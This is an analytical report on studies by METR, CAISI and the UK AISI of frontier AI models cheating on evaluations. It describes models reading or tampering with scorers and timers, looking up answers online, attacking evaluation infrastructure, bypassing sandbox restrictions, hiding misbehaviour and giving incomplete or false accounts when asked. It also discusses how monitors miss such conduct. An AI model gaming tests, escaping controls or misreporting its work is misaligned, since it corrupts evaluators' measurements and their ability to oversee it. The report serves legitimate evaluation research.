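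Few of these tasks require the model to break into anything, so cheating is easier to recognise than in a CTF task. For example, a programmer asked to speed up code has no good reason to alter the clock that times it.

### What o3 did to the scorer

The term "reward hacking", which OpenAI also used for the Docker run, comes from reinforcement learning, where training can reward behaviour that nobody wanted. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a harmless example from OpenAI. A model that graded answers during training gave higher marks to those that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models in training learned to mention them. Their answers then became training material for newer models, which picked up the habit.

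Cheating made the scores on METR's tasks meaningless. In one task, o3 had to make a piece of code run faster. The scorer would run o3's version, compare its answer with the correct one and time it. o3 submitted code that skipped the calculation and returned the correct answer, which it found in memory, where the scorer had already stored it. METR also found that o3 had interfered with the timing so that its code appeared to run faster than it did.

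Some of these runs were easy to identify as cheating because their scores were impossibly high. Cheating that produces a plausible score is harder to notice, so METR also checks transcripts. In 2025, METR tested six models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, running each model eight times on 131 tasks. A monitor built on o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, rated the transcripts for cheating, and staff read those that scored at least 8 out of 10. METR gave a zero to the runs it identified as cheating.

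### Why the rates differed between two sets of tasks

METR found that o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on RE-Bench, a small set of open-ended research problems in machine learning. On one of those problems, it cheated in every run. On HCAST, a larger and more varied set of software tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%).

METR's main explanation is that o3 could see the whole scoring program on the RE-Bench tasks. A model that can read this program can learn where the correct answer is stored and how the timer works, instead of having to guess.

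This is plausible, but the two sets also differ in other ways. RE-Bench problems have no natural finishing point, since code can always be a little faster, so a model can still gain points after it has finished the honest work. RE-Bench also has so few tasks that a single one can change the overall rate a lot. METR would have to run the same tasks with the scoring program visible and then hidden to isolate the effect of seeing it.

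If METR is right, the 0.7% partly reflects a lack of opportunity and is not a reliable measure of o3's underlying tendency to cheat. The same problem affects OpenAI's statement that o1 did no reward hacking on its cybersecurity tasks. Hiding the scorer is an obvious remedy, but an engineer who wants to speed up a program needs to know what is being timed. Hiding it may also work less well on stronger models, since GPT-5.6 Sol later searched for the parts of the scorer that METR had hidden.

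A separate study, *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, adapted one of METR's RE-Bench tasks, Palisade's chess game, and two tests of whether a model resists being shut down. Of the five models tested, o3 cheated by far the most, followed by o1-preview. The three Claude models cheated less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was both the judge and one of the models tested, so small differences between models deserve little weight. The large gap between o3 and the rest fits what METR and Palisade each found.

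### What o3 said about its own conduct

METR asked o3 whether its behaviour was in line with what the user wanted. o3 said no in all ten trials.

o3 could tell that the user did not intend for it to return the scorer's own answer. METR concludes that the model understood the user's wishes well enough and did not act on them. This matters for Bergstrom's objection about chess, that a model can hardly be accused of cheating when it only uses the moves available to it.

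The answers are weaker evidence about what o3 was thinking while it worked. It may not have considered the user's wishes until METR asked about them. The ten answers show only that o3 would admit its cheating when asked, which the models in AISI's later study often would not do.

Clearer instructions did not stop o3 from cheating, which suggests that it had not simply misunderstood the task. In a table that MIRI prints next to its account of METR's findings, the cheating rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. The rise may be due to chance. The study that adapted METR's task also found that o3 often cheated after being told not to. In the dreadnode study, by contrast, cheating fell sharply once the prompt listed the forbidden actions. Naming specific actions instead of appealing to the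 designer's intentions may partly explain the different result, but the models and tasks also differed.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and how METR found it

In June 2026, METR (2026) published results from its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating on these tasks as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. The first part of this definition resembles CAISI's, because exploiting a bug counts as cheating even if no rule forbids it.

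In one of METR's two examples, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that METR uses to score solutions. In the other, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. o3 had done similar things, but it could often read the scorer openly, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had to get at material that METR had hidden. This makes it unlikely that the model simply misunderstood which files were available.

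METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on its ReAct harness, a program that lets a model alternate between reasoning and using tools. METR does not publish the rate, and it notes that prompt wording and task instructions can influence how often a model cheats. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* presents the finding as a record among all publicly tested models, but METR's claim covers only its own tests on one harness.

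OpenAI also acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card for GPT-5.6, according to R&D World.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of published measurements, describes how it normally looks for cheating. METR runs each model six times on each task, for a total of about a thousand runs per model. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious transcripts, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. Because keywords only help select runs for review, this procedure depends on them less than the detector that Milner and colleagues tested.

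METR also had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought but does not say how many of the cheating runs it would have missed without that access.

### What the reasoning showed

METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness", meaning an understanding of its own circumstances, and that it reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR does not quote the model's reasoning or report whether the model described its shortcuts as forbidden before it took them.

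METR lists concealing misbehaviour among the model's faults, based on its own observations and on incidents that OpenAI shared with it. In some of those incidents, the model tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence. The Decoder writes that the model tried to cover its tracks during the software tests, but METR's wording is less specific, and some or all of the concealment may have happened while OpenAI was using the model internally.

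METR was nevertheless somewhat reassured because the misconduct was fairly overt, OpenAI had detected it and shared the details, and OpenAI had avoided training the model against its chain of thought. Such training could teach a model to keep its intentions out of the text while still acting on them. METR argues that since OpenAI caught these faults, it would probably also catch more dangerous ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

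METR's earlier *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) gives the argument some support. It notes that models that had to reason in writing to make use of a clue almost always left enough in the text for a monitor to notice. But catching overt misconduct mainly shows that the monitoring works on overt misconduct. Fewer reports could mean either that a model behaved well or that it hid its behaviour well. METR recognises this and says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer of these faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks a test before release cannot settle the matter, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR examined OpenAI's agents again later that summer, after the attack on Hugging Face.

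OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR says this review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Since the published findings are unflattering to OpenAI, there is no obvious sign that the review softened them.

### Three ways to score a cheating run

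Once METR identifies a cheating run, it can count the run as a failure, discard it or count it as a success. The choice can change a model's score substantially. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, succeeding honestly in 30, cheating in 20 and failing in 50.

| Treatment of the 20 cheating runs | Calculation | Score | Honest successes assumed among the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 30 of 100 | 30% | 0 |
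| Discard | 30 of 80 | 37.5% | 7.5 |
| Count as successes | 50 of 100 | 50% | 20 |

The last column shows what each rule assumes the model could have done if it had worked honestly. Nobody observed this, because the model took the shortcut in those 20 runs.

Counting the runs as failures, which is METR's standard rule, assumes that the model would have failed every time without cheating. The rule ensures that a model gains nothing by cheating, but it gives a fair estimate of honest ability only if models never cheat when they could succeed honestly. The hint experiment by Gerson and Aditya suggests this is not always so, since some models cheated when honest help was still available to them. On the RE-Bench task where o3 cheated every time, it scores zero under this rule, although it may have been able to do part of the work.

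Discarding the cheating runs assumes that the model would have succeeded in them as often as it did in the others, at a rate of 37.5%. That is doubtful if a model cheats more when it finds a task hard, as o3 and GPT-5 did after losing a practice game. The remaining runs would then be the easier ones, and the score would be too high.

Counting cheating as success assumes that the model could have solved all 20 tasks honestly. That assumption is very generous to a model that copied the answer, and it is mainly useful for setting an upper limit. The model's honest score would have been between 30% and 50%, whatever it would have done in those runs.

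These limits hold only if the evaluators find all the cheating. If they miss 5 of the 20 cheating runs, those 5 count as honest successes and the strictest rule gives 35% instead of 30%. Closing the loophole and running the tasks again is a better way to narrow the range, but it is slow and may reveal another loophole.

### From a score to a time horizon

METR's headline measure, the 50% time horizon, is more sensitive to this choice than a simple percentage would be. It is the length of task that METR predicts a model will complete successfully half the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which put o3's time horizon at about 110 minutes.

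METR obtained three results for GPT-5.6 Sol:

- With cheating counted as failure, the horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- With the cheating runs discarded, it was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- With cheating counted as success, it was more than 270 hours.

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust.

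The results are so far apart because of how METR calculates the horizon. It plots the model's success rate against the length of the tasks, fits a curve that falls as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. For example, if a model succeeds on 40% of 16-hour tasks, and its odds of success fall by about 40% each time the length doubles, the curve crosses 50% at about 9 hours. If counting the cheats as successes raises the rate on 16-hour tasks to 70%, and the odds fall at the same pace, the horizon becomes about 52 hours, almost six times as long.

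The second figure in that example is also well above the 16-hour tasks that produced it. METR has the same problem with its real tasks and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The estimates of 71 and 270 hours are both far above that limit. Discarding runs worsened the problem by leaving METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

The 11.3-hour figure is the most useful of the three because it follows METR's usual rule and falls within the range that the tasks can measure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* uses it to place GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. This reasonably describes the published scores, but an interval from 5 to 40 hours is too wide to support a firm ranking. Any cheating that METR missed on a long task would also have raised the estimate.

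The 270-hour figure is about 24 times the lowest one. METR's 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and at that pace a 24-fold increase would take more than two and a half years. Changing the rule for handling cheating could therefore move a model by years on a chart that uses these horizons to track AI progress.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models on software and research tasks, and that it could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. This evidence is relevant, but it does not replace the independent measurement that METR had set out to make, because the scores came from the model's developer and a trend cannot show whether a particular model departs from it.

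### What METR has changed since

METR had not replaced the June estimates by early September 2026. Its page of measurements had no entry for GPT-5.6 Sol and had last been updated on 8 May. METR's policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the number. Cheating is a likely reason for the missing entry, but limited capacity is another possible one, since METR says it cannot cover every model.

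METR has since changed the tasks. On 20 November 2026, it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report.

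Longer tasks should help with the 16-hour limit, but METR would still have to decide how to score a model that cheats on them, and each cheating run could matter more if there are few long tasks. The open-ended tasks may do more to reduce cheating. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs themselves and found none useful. When a person does the scoring, there is no stored answer for a model to copy, although a model might still impress that person with work that only looks good.

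Newer models may also cheat less. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, citing TechCrunch, reports on a test by the security startup Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. Gray Swan's scenarios are not METR's tasks, and CheatBench had put the earlier GPT-6 Astra at 48.2%, so the low figure may be due in large part to the choice of test. METR also said in June that this kind of result could make it more worried, because a low rate of detected cheating can mean that a model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better.

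## CAISI's search of past transcripts for cheating

In 2025, CAISI searched for false passes in the transcripts of tests it had already scored. METR, by contrast, looked for cheating before it published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

CAISI, a centre within NIST, compares AI models from different developers. NIST reported that in one evaluation, models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. False passes can distort a comparison like this. *Background*, the opening chapter of CAISI's write-up on cheating, points out that loopholes in effect penalise models that more closely follow the intent of their instructions.

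### How the tool worked

CAISI had too many transcripts for its staff to read, so it built a tool that uses AI models to review them. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, each reviewer model received the transcript, the original score, information about the intended solution, and a list of the kinds of cheating known to be possible on the benchmark. The list included examples of what to count and what to ignore, and a general category for any other cheating.

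Each reviewer model named the kind of cheating, cited the relevant messages, justified its verdict and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. It could also note that the cheating had led directly to a pass. The tool combined the verdicts of three such models, and CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5, so ratings of 9, 4 and 2 would just qualify.

The reviewers made many mistakes on CTF tasks at first. Designers hide flags in many places, so an honest solution can look like a shortcut to a reader who does not know where the flag was supposed to be. CAISI found that the reviewers became much more reliable once they had the official solutions. CAISI deliberately made early versions of the tool over-report cheating, because staff could dismiss a false alarm but would never see a case the tool missed. Where the reviewers disagreed, staff looked for an unclear rule and rewrote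 it.

People checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported, so those cases are fairly reliable. The totals are less reliable because nobody checked the transcripts that the tool had passed as clean, and Hamin and Edelman call their rates lower bounds. The risk of missing cheating is higher in long transcripts. Kouremetis and colleagues added their pattern-matching program because their AI judge overlooked signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages.

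CAISI has since contributed its methods to a joint paper with AISI and other evaluators on how to build such tools, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

### Answers found online on Cybench

Zhang and colleagues took Cybench's 40 tasks from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The fastest human team needed two minutes for the easiest task and almost 25 hours for the hardest. Zhang and colleagues chose recent tasks so that models were less likely to have seen the solutions in training, but a model could still look up a solution during the test, since the competitions' organisers had published detailed write-ups.

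In 2024, this hardly mattered. When Zhang and colleagues gave two models a web search tool, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 17.5% to 20% and GPT-4o's fell from 17.5% to 15%, a change of one task each.

CAISI found three instances in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench task with a flag or walkthrough it found online, and one in which o3 did. It found none for the other models, which included Claude Opus 4, o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, and which it describes as older and less capable than GPT-5 and o3. The count includes only searches that led to a solved task, so the difference may reflect skill at searching as much as willingness to search.

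In an excerpt CAISI published from one of GPT-5's runs, the model downloaded a walkthrough of the task with an ordinary command-line tool and searched it for "HTB", the letters that mark a flag from the Hack The Box competition. The search returned the flag, and GPT-5 submitted it in its next turn. It was probably not looking for a hint, because it searched the page for the answer rather than an explanation of the attack. But it broke no stated rule, since CAISI had not yet banned look-ups.

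The scorer could not detect the cheating because the flag was correct. The original Cybench scorer is even easier to satisfy. Zhang and colleagues designed it to pass a model if the flag appears in the output of any command, so a model could pass just by opening a walkthrough that contains the flag.

The effect on GPT-5's score was probably small. NIST reports that the model scored 73.5% on Cybench's 40 tasks. If every task had the same number of attempts, that score requires at least five attempts per task, or 200 runs in total. If the three false passes were among those runs, they raised the score by at most 1.5 percentage points.

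### Unintended solutions on CVE-Bench

CAISI found a higher rate of successful cheating, at least 4.8% of runs, on its own non-public version of CVE-Bench. On this benchmark, a model must use a specific, publicly known vulnerability to cause a particular effect on a server, such as creating a file or making the server stop responding. The scorer checks only whether the effect occurred.

Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o all got past the scorer without using the intended vulnerability. GPT-4o produced the flood of data described earlier, on a task that required it to trap the server in an endless loop with one specially written request. CAISI notes that several models exploited the same few tasks, which suggests that the loopholes in those tasks mattered more than the traits of any one model.

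All these models attacked the intended server, though by the wrong method. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) describes a shortcut in the public CVE-Bench that bypassed the target altogether. In some tasks, the agent had to make a vulnerable website send a request to a second, forbidden server, but the scorer checked only whether that server had received a request. Agents based on GPT-4o sent one directly over the network that connected the containers, without hacking the website.

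Zhu and colleagues noticed the problem because the agents consistently passed a fairly complex task that the researchers did not expect GPT-4o to manage. They then changed the second server to accept traffic only from the website, and success rates fell by up to 10%.

A separate fix had a larger effect. In nine tasks, the scorer searched the database's log for a command typical of the intended attack, so an agent could pass even if the database never ran that command. Zhu and colleagues now require the agent to extract specific data, and success rates have fallen by up to 32.5%. They present the drop as cheating prevented, but some of it may come from agents that carried out a real attack and then failed to extract the data, which would have passed the old test but would fail the new one.

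Successful cheating was rarer on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. There, o3 solved two of 498 tasks after reading newer versions of the code, and o4-mini passed five by disabling checks or tailoring its code to the tests. In one excerpt, o3 wrote that it would download the published change for "a lesson".

### Attempts that failed

CAISI found that models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. All 14 models in one part of its Cybench analysis tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts. None guessed correctly. Some models also edited their own copy of a target's source code to weaken its protections, which had no effect on the real target.

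Neither of these is clearly cheating. CAISI presumes that the models editing their copies hoped to change the real target, but a researcher might make the same edits to study how the program works. Kouremetis and colleagues do not count a guessed flag as cheating. A wrong guess also does not affect the score, so these figures are a better measure of how often models try unlikely routes than of how many passes are false.

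### Why later audits found more

In April 2026, Adam Stein, Davis Brown and colleagues published *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks*, an independent audit of several benchmarks. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, it found that 16 successful Cybench runs, by four models, had relied on public write-ups or overwritten tests. Cybench checks for a flag rather than running code tests, so most or all of the 16 runs probably relied on write-ups. Three months later, Kouremetis and colleagues published their own study, which reported a far higher figure.

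| Audit | Passes that involved cheating | Compared with | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman (CAISI) | 4 | all runs, passed or failed | 0.3% |
| Stein, Brown and colleagues | 16 | 464 passes | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, with no rule against look-ups | 78 | 210 passes | 37.1% |

CAISI's rate looks so low partly because it includes failed runs. Four cases at a rate of 0.3% means there were roughly 1,100 to 1,600 runs. If a third of those passed, the rate among passes would be about 1%. That is still below 3.4%, but the counts are only 4 and 16, so a different mix of models could easily explain the remaining difference.

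The same adjustment barely narrows the gap with Kouremetis and colleagues, whose 78 passes make up about 15% of all 506 runs in that condition. They suggest that other evaluators may have suppressed cheating with default instructions against it, but this cannot explain CAISI's low count on Cybench, where look-ups were not banned either.

Differences in the tools and models are a more likely explanation. Kouremetis and colleagues gave their models a dedicated web search tool, whereas CAISI's models had to fetch pages with general coding tools. A search tool makes look-ups easier, and models may also take it as a sign that look-ups are allowed. Nearly all of the models in the later study were also newer. Neither study found that DeepSeek's R1-0528, which both tested, had passed a task by looking up the answer, but this is weak evidence because the model passed so few tasks in the later study.

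The two studies also defined cheating differently. CAISI counted a run as cheating only if the look-up produced the solution. Kouremetis and colleagues' judge treated any search for the solution as a violation, whatever it returned. Under that standard, a run in which the model searched for a walkthrough, found nothing and then solved the task honestly would count as a cheated pass.

The 37.1% figure is therefore not the share of passes that the models were unable to earn legitimately. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 tasks when no rule forbade look-ups, and 11 of those passes involved cheating. When the prompt told it to solve the tasks legitimately, it passed 20 without cheating in any of them, so it had evidently been looking up answers it did not need.

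On other tasks, the look-ups did hide a limit in the models' ability. Five tasks account for 40 of the 78 cheated passes, and no model solved any of the five honestly in that condition. One was Robust CBC, the task that had taken the fastest human team almost 25 hours. Three models passed it, all by cheating, and no model solved it honestly under any of the prompts.

### Looking up an answer and attacking the set-up

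The look-ups on Cybench used an internet connection that the evaluators had left open. CAISI's other examples also depended on access the models already had, including the Cybench flag left in a readable configuration file. CAISI describes no run like o1-preview's, in which a model took control of the software that ran the containers. The closest case is from Zhu and colleagues, where the agents used an unintended network route but did not have to break into anything to reach it.

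Kouremetis and colleagues recorded look-ups separately from what they call infrastructure probing, in which a model searches its own container or the surrounding cloud service for the flag or the evaluator's files. Without a rule, 161 of the 167 runs with cheating involved the web and 15 involved probing (some involved both). Under the strictest prompt, 25 involved the web and 20 involved probing. Seven models that had not probed before began to do so, which may mean that blocking one shortcut led them to try another. But each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so chance could explain some of the change.

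The commands in the GPT-5 excerpt alone establish what the model did. CAISI does not report whether GPT-5 regarded the look-up as legitimate.

Kouremetis and colleagues print three excerpts that include more of the models' own words. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on a website task for more than 200 messages, ran out of ideas and wrote that it would look for known write-ups. It found the missing trick in one, adapted it and used it to attack the target and capture the flag. On a different task, Claude Opus 4.8 gave up after about 37 messages. It remarked that the problem was complex and came from a known competition, then downloaded the organisers' solutions and copied the flag from one of them. Neither model had a rule against looking up solutions, and both said what they were about to do.

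Under the strictest prompt, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus found a write-up after about 145 messages and wrote that it should not read it. It kept trying to solve the task for roughly another 80 messages, then opened the write-up and used the answer. In its reasoning, the model disclosed both that it was doing this and that it knew the rules prohibited it.

All three excerpts concern look-ups, and there is much less evidence of what models write when they exploit the test set-up itself. Zhu and colleagues describe how the GPT-4o agents reached the forbidden server, but not how the agents explained doing so.

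## The UK AI Security Institute's study of five models, 2026

On 21 July 2026, AISI published an analysis of how often five leading models tried to cheat on its CTF tasks. CAISI had mostly found models looking up answers or attacking the target server in a way the task didn't intend. AISI also found attacks on the test infrastructure. It compared what the models did with what they wrote at the time and what they admitted afterwards.

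### How AISI ran the study

AISI used its ordinary CTF tasks, each with a defined scope and rules that limit how the model may solve it. AISI did not prompt any of the models to cheat.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* both report that each model made 475 runs. That total may come from five attempts at each of 95 tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a suite of 95 CTF tasks, and AISI has given models five attempts per task in another, similar evaluation.

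AISI used a monitor built on a language model to find the cheating. The monitor read the full record of each run, including the tested model's reasoning, and labelled both the run as a whole and the individual actions in it. The action labels let AISI look at what a model had written about the specific step that counted as cheating. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on cheating that people had already identified to estimate how many cases it would miss.

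### Why the rates are lower bounds

AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cheating. For example, if the monitor caught only three-quarters of the runs in which a model cheated, a reported rate of 12.6% would mean a true rate of 16.8%.

AISI does not give the monitor's estimated miss rate in its account. Such an estimate would probably be too low, because the test examples were all cases that a person had spotted, and the monitor may do worse on cheating that people overlook.

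False alarms raise the rates, so the figures are lower bounds only if the monitor missed at least as many cheating runs as it wrongly flagged. CAISI had people check every successful case it reported, whereas AISI does not say that anyone confirmed each run behind these rates. The rates are probably too low, as AISI says, but that is a judgement about the monitor.

The monitor may also have worked better on some models than on others. It had less reasoning to analyze when a model wrote little, as Opus 4.7 often did, or when AISI lacked full access to the reasoning, as with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. This makes small differences between the models harder to interpret.

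All the rates include failed attempts. AISI's staff separately read transcripts by hand before publishing any capability score, and AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected its published results. The Next Web reports this as a statement that no model has got past the manual review undetected. That is a stronger claim than AISI made, and AISI could not support it, because it cannot count cheating it failed to notice.

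### How often each model tried to cheat

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for all five models. *最新安全评估报告* ("Latest safety assessment report"), by the technology writer 茄子 (2026), adds the number of runs for the three OpenAI models. The two Claude counts below are calculated from their rates. The last column shows how well each model did in separate capability tests on the hardest of AISI's four levels of CTF task.

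| Model | Runs with attempted cheating, of 475 | Rate | Success on expert tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% | no comparable figure |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% | 48.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% | 68.6% |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol are only seven runs apart, and the two Claude models are only six apart, so chance could easily explain the order of each company's models.

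The difference between the companies is larger. The OpenAI models tried to cheat in 181 of 1,425 runs (12.7%) and the Anthropic models in 80 of 950 (8.4%). A gap of that size would be very unlikely to arise by chance if every run were independent. But repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome, so these runs are weaker evidence than the same number of independent runs would be.

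Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) cited the study as evidence that OpenAI's models are not the only ones that try to cheat on evaluations. The Claude results support this, but the study covers only two developers, so it cannot show how Google's or xAI's models would behave on the same tasks.

AISI found no clear trend between a model's capability and its rate of cheating. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are about equally good at the expert tasks, but GPT-5.5 tried to cheat in 17 more runs. Opus 4.7 has the lowest expert score of the four models with one in the table, and the second-lowest rate of cheating. AISI concludes that a developer's training methods, including alignment training, substantially affect how often a model cheats. The gap in cheating between the two companies' models is consistent with that.

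Five models are too few to rule out anything but a strong relationship between capability and cheating. A flat trend could also hide two effects that cancel out. A stronger model can solve more tasks honestly, so it has less reason to look for shortcuts, but it is also better at finding them when it looks. To separate these effects, AISI would have to compare models on tasks that none of them could solve honestly.

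### The kinds of cheating

AISI lists three common kinds of cheating:

- searching the internet for a solution
- attacking a system that is not the target, or gaining extra privileges on it, including the system on which the model itself is running
- probing the evaluation software to see whether it will reveal the answer.

The study also mentions models that got around the sandbox's network restrictions, visited forbidden outside resources, misused access rights they found in the test environment, or submitted guesses. Models often tried several methods over the course of the evaluation, sometimes more than one in a single run.

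According to The Decoder, the GPT models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while the Claude models tended to bypass sandbox restrictions. GPT-5.6 Sol searched for solutions more than any other model. Mythos Preview had a particularly high rate of violations that AISI grouped as "other".

The overall cheating rate counts a wrong guess, which harms nobody, the same as a successful attack on a host machine, which could expose other tests and their data. It is therefore a poor way to rank the models by how dangerous their cheating is. The Claude models cheated less often, but getting past a sandbox's restrictions is potentially one of the more harmful actions on the list.

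The Decoder connects GPT-5.6 Sol's searches with the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models were also looking for a benchmark solution. But searching a public website for a walkthrough is very different from breaking into a company that hosts one, and a high rate of searching is not good evidence that a model would break into a company.

### The unsolvable task and the outside service

AISI's most serious example came from a task that was impossible to solve because AISI had accidentally misconfigured it. The model kept trying, and it wrote and ran code on an external internet service in an attempt to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert.

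The attempt did no damage and leaked no information. AISI acknowledges that the attempt could have succeeded on less secure infrastructure, and says it has since strengthened its systems. It does not name the model.

The case resembles o1-preview's Docker run, which also began with a broken task. But o1-preview found an exposed interface while looking for its target, and first used it to try to repair the task. The model in AISI's test used a computer system unrelated to the evaluation to target the evaluator, which is much harder to describe as troubleshooting. An honest model could have reported that the task seemed to be broken, and AISI would have learned about its mistake sooner.

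The alert was the first sign that AISI mentions, so ordinary computer security appears to have caught this case before anyone read the transcript. CyberScoop's *AI models keep getting caught cheating* suggests that the model could have got in if AISI had not been monitoring. But an alert does not necessarily stop an attack, and AISI instead credits the secure design of its infrastructure.

AISI does not describe what the model wrote while doing this or what it said about it later, so it is unclear whether the model realised that the task was impossible or recognised AISI's systems as off limits. The case is separate from AISI's own security incident of 25 to 28 July, which happened after the study came out.

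One such attempt could do more harm than dozens of web searches. AISI argues that the consequences of cheating could grow even if the rate stays the same, because more capable models may find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect.

### What the models wrote before they cheated

AISI examined the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, the three models whose chain of thought it could read in full. It found that they often did not reason about the cheating at all.

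The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases. These cases are probably single actions rather than whole runs, since no whole number of runs out of 43 rounds to 87%.

Opus 4.7 adjusts how much reasoning it writes, so the 87% is not evidence that it was hiding something. A model that skips reasoning for most routine commands would also skip it for most commands that break a rule. The figure would be more suspicious if Opus 4.7 wrote reasoning before most of its legitimate actions, but AISI does not give that comparison. Either way, a monitor that read only the chain of thought would have had no reasoning to check in most of these cases.

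GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of an unauthorised action in 40% of cases, according to The Decoder. This problem differs from Opus 4.7's because the reasoning text may exist without revealing the action. The text could omit the action or present it as an ordinary step. In the second case, a reader who knew the task's rules might still recognise the cheating.

GPT-5.6 Sol did not necessarily admit to breaking the rules in the other 60%. A sign of an unauthorised action might be a clear statement that the rules forbid it, or only a mention of the system the model was about to attack. The Decoder gives no corresponding figure for Mythos Preview.

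In some cases, AISI saw much more explicit reasoning, in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. According to 茄子, the published excerpts from GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos Preview show two lines of thought. In one, the model recognises that it would be overstepping and decides to stop. In the other, it notices that the action breaks a restriction, finds an excuse and carries on.

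A study of cheating can easily miss cases where a model considers a shortcut and rejects it, because the monitor has nothing to count unless the model cheats elsewhere in the run. AISI published examples of models rejecting shortcuts and of models cheating after thinking about the rules, but did not report how common each was. Its results therefore show that thinking about the rules does not always prevent cheating, but not whether it makes cheating less likely.

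### What the models said afterwards

AISI also asked the models about their behaviour, including whether they had done anything suspicious or cheated. The models did not consistently name what they had done, and they called it wrong less than half the time.

For catching cheating, whether a model discloses what it did matters more than whether it admits that the action was wrong. An evaluator who knows what the model did can throw out the score, even if the model insists that the action was allowed. Much of the press coverage focused on whether the models admitted wrongdoing. The Next Web wrote that most of them would not, which makes it easy to miss that some of them did disclose the action.

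AISI's percentage measures how often models called their rule-breaking wrong, not how many of the five models did so. CyberScoop reported it as fewer than 50% of the models. For both GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos Preview, AISI published one answer in which the model called its action acceptable and one in which it called its action unacceptable.

METR and AISI asked different questions, so AISI's results are not directly comparable with METR's for o3, although they look worse. In all ten of METR's trials, o3 answered that its behaviour was not what the user wanted. A model can give that answer and still maintain that no rule forbade the behaviour.

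Asking the model whether it cheated may still be worthwhile as a quick first check, because an admission helps staff find where to look in a long transcript. Given AISI's results, however, a denial is not a good reason to skip reading the transcript.

### Misunderstanding or evasion

CyberScoop describes the models as willing to deceive their users in order to complete a task. AISI does not make this claim, and its definition of cheating does not require an intent to deceive.

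AISI accepts that some of the cheating may have come from misunderstanding. The Decoder summarises a passage in which GPT-5.6 Sol asked itself whether using a cluster API, an interface for controlling a group of machines, would violate the stated rules. It then chose a different action that was also prohibited. The Decoder concludes that the model weighed up cheating and cheated anyway, but the model could equally have dropped the first option because of the rules and wrongly believed that the second was allowed.

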